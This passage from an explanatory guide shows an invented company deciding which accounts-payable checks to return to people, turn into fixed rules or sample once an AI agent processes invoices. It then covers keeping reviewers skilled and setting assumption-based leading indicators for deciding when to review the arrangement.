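The team also stores each correction and gives it to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for capturing these corrections once "accepted whatever text was pending". A correction that applies to every future case is in effect a new fixed rule, and somebody should approve and test it as one.

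Permissions can widen gradually. On its architecture blog, AWS describes a scheme that starts every new agent with permission only to read and list, however well it did in tests. An agent that scores well enough can then make changes with a person's approval. The score covers the agent's last 50 actions, and a problem that affects one case in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among them. A good score is a reason to trust the agent with routine work, but it is almost no evidence of how the agent handles rare fraud.

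### Decisions for the invented company

The company can now fill in its decisions.

| Check | Evidence | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank account belongs to the supplier | The officer removed nine payments to changed accounts in a quarter. The agent missed one bad invoice of 36 in the replay | **Restore a human decision.** Treasury phones the number in the signed contract, and the agent loses permission to change bank details | Head of treasury |
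| The company has not already paid for these goods | Clerks' notes confirm the check. The agent missed four cases | **Fixed rule.** The software subtracts each paid quantity from the delivery and blocks anything beyond it | Accounts payable manager |
| The supplier has finished the work | Two clerks and the warehouse confirm the check. The agent missed six cases | **Missing information.** The department that ordered the work confirms completion before the agent can pay an invoice above €500 | Accounts payable manager |
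| The department needed this, at roughly this price | The supervisor refused four of 2,400 invoices, all below €50,000, and admits approving the 60 at month-end unread | **Sample.** Department heads review 50 a month, and the company reconsiders if they find more than one bad invoice in a quarter | Finance director |
| The money reached the supplier | The officer read the bank's notices of returned payments | **Second automated check.** A separate program reads the notices and reopens the invoice | Head of treasury |
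| The supplier can still deliver what the company pays for in advance | One clerk made this check. The agent missed two cases, worth €3,100 | **Accept the loss** for six months, or until it passes €4,000 in a quarter. No advance payment may exceed €10,000 | Head of purchasing |

The €500 limit is based on Clerk B's statement that she would have paid a €400 bill without asking. The supervisor's full approval is not restored for invoices below €50,000, because it would take about 114 hours a quarter at three minutes per invoice, and her answer about the month-end batch suggests that it often wouldn't check anything.

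The table omits one check because its replacement happens outside the payments office. If a director emails to demand an urgent payment, purchasing now phones the director before creating an order, because once the agent sees a matching order it is too late to ask whether the request was genuine.

The company should test these decisions too, by running the 14 missed invoices, and some it had set aside, through the new arrangement. It should also watch for extra delays, since a department that takes three weeks to confirm finished work creates a new problem for its suppliers.

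### Keeping the reviewers' skill

Friedrichsen's warning about supervisors who have never done the job applies to whoever takes over the treasury officer's phone calls. It also applies to Somarouthu's team, whose on-call engineers now review finished investigations instead of starting their own.

Bainbridge suggested letting process plant operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. An office can do the same by giving each reviewer 20 invoices a week to decide without seeing the agent's answers. At three minutes each, this takes an hour. The company can also compare the reviewers' decisions with the agent's every week, which gives it some of the benefit of a shadow run without setting up another one.

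New staff who will have to judge strange cases need more than an hour. They should spend several weeks processing ordinary invoices, because an odd one is hard to recognise without knowing what that supplier's normal ones look like. A manager who counts only invoices processed will see this as waste, so the inventory should list the time as part of what the human check requires.

### When to reopen the inventory

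An inventory describes one arrangement of people and software, and either can change within weeks. The owners should review it after any of four events.

- **A new model.** The gap between teams and single agents varied unpredictably in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A better model can therefore be worse at one particular check, and the company should repeat its replay and planted errors before it switches.
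- **Wider permissions.** If the agent gains access to another system, the company should compare its access with what people had and work through the new unsafe actions.
- **Higher volume.** Twice as many invoices bring roughly twice as many rare problems, and a reviewer with the same hours has half as long for each. Robodebt showed that higher volume can also bring in cases that people had sensibly left alone.
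- **The departure of the last person who did the work.** The company should interview this person before they go, even if it has done so before, and find out which entries rest on their memory alone.

A change in a neighbouring team or a temporary safeguard can also make the inventory out of date. Amazon's "controlled friction" reportedly lasted 90 days, so an inventory that listed it as a replacement would have needed to include an end date.

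Some changes happen without a noticeable event. Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, proposed assumption-based leading indicators to detect them. Every safeguard depends on assumptions, and an accident becomes more likely when one of them stops being true. A leading indicator is a sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening, and it should appear before the loss. Counting false payments is a lagging measure because the money has already gone.

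To build one, the analyst writes down an assumption, decides how and how often to test it, and agrees in advance what to do if it fails. Leveson advises choosing assumptions by their vulnerability (whether they could plausibly stop being true) rather than by a guessed probability. The organisation can also take what she calls shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails.

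The invented company writes this indicator for its check on unfinished work.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Departments confirm that work is complete only when it is |
| Test | The accounts payable manager picks ten paid invoices at random and goes to see the work, or asks someone who uses it |
| How often | Every month, within a week of payment |
| Warning sign | Any job that was unfinished on the day the department confirmed it |
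| Response | A person approves every invoice for that kind of work until the manager finds the cause |
| Shaping action | The confirmation form asks for the date of the final visit and the name of the person who inspected the work |
| Hedging action | New contracts let the company keep back 10% of the price for 30 days |

If departments wrongly confirm one invoice in ten, a month's test has a 65% chance of finding at least one wrong confirmation, and three months' tests have a 96% chance. If they wrongly confirm one in 100, the chance over three months is only 26%, so finding none in that time doesn't prove that the confirmations are reliable. The manager could test more invoices, or choose invoices from departments that always confirm within a minute of receiving the form.
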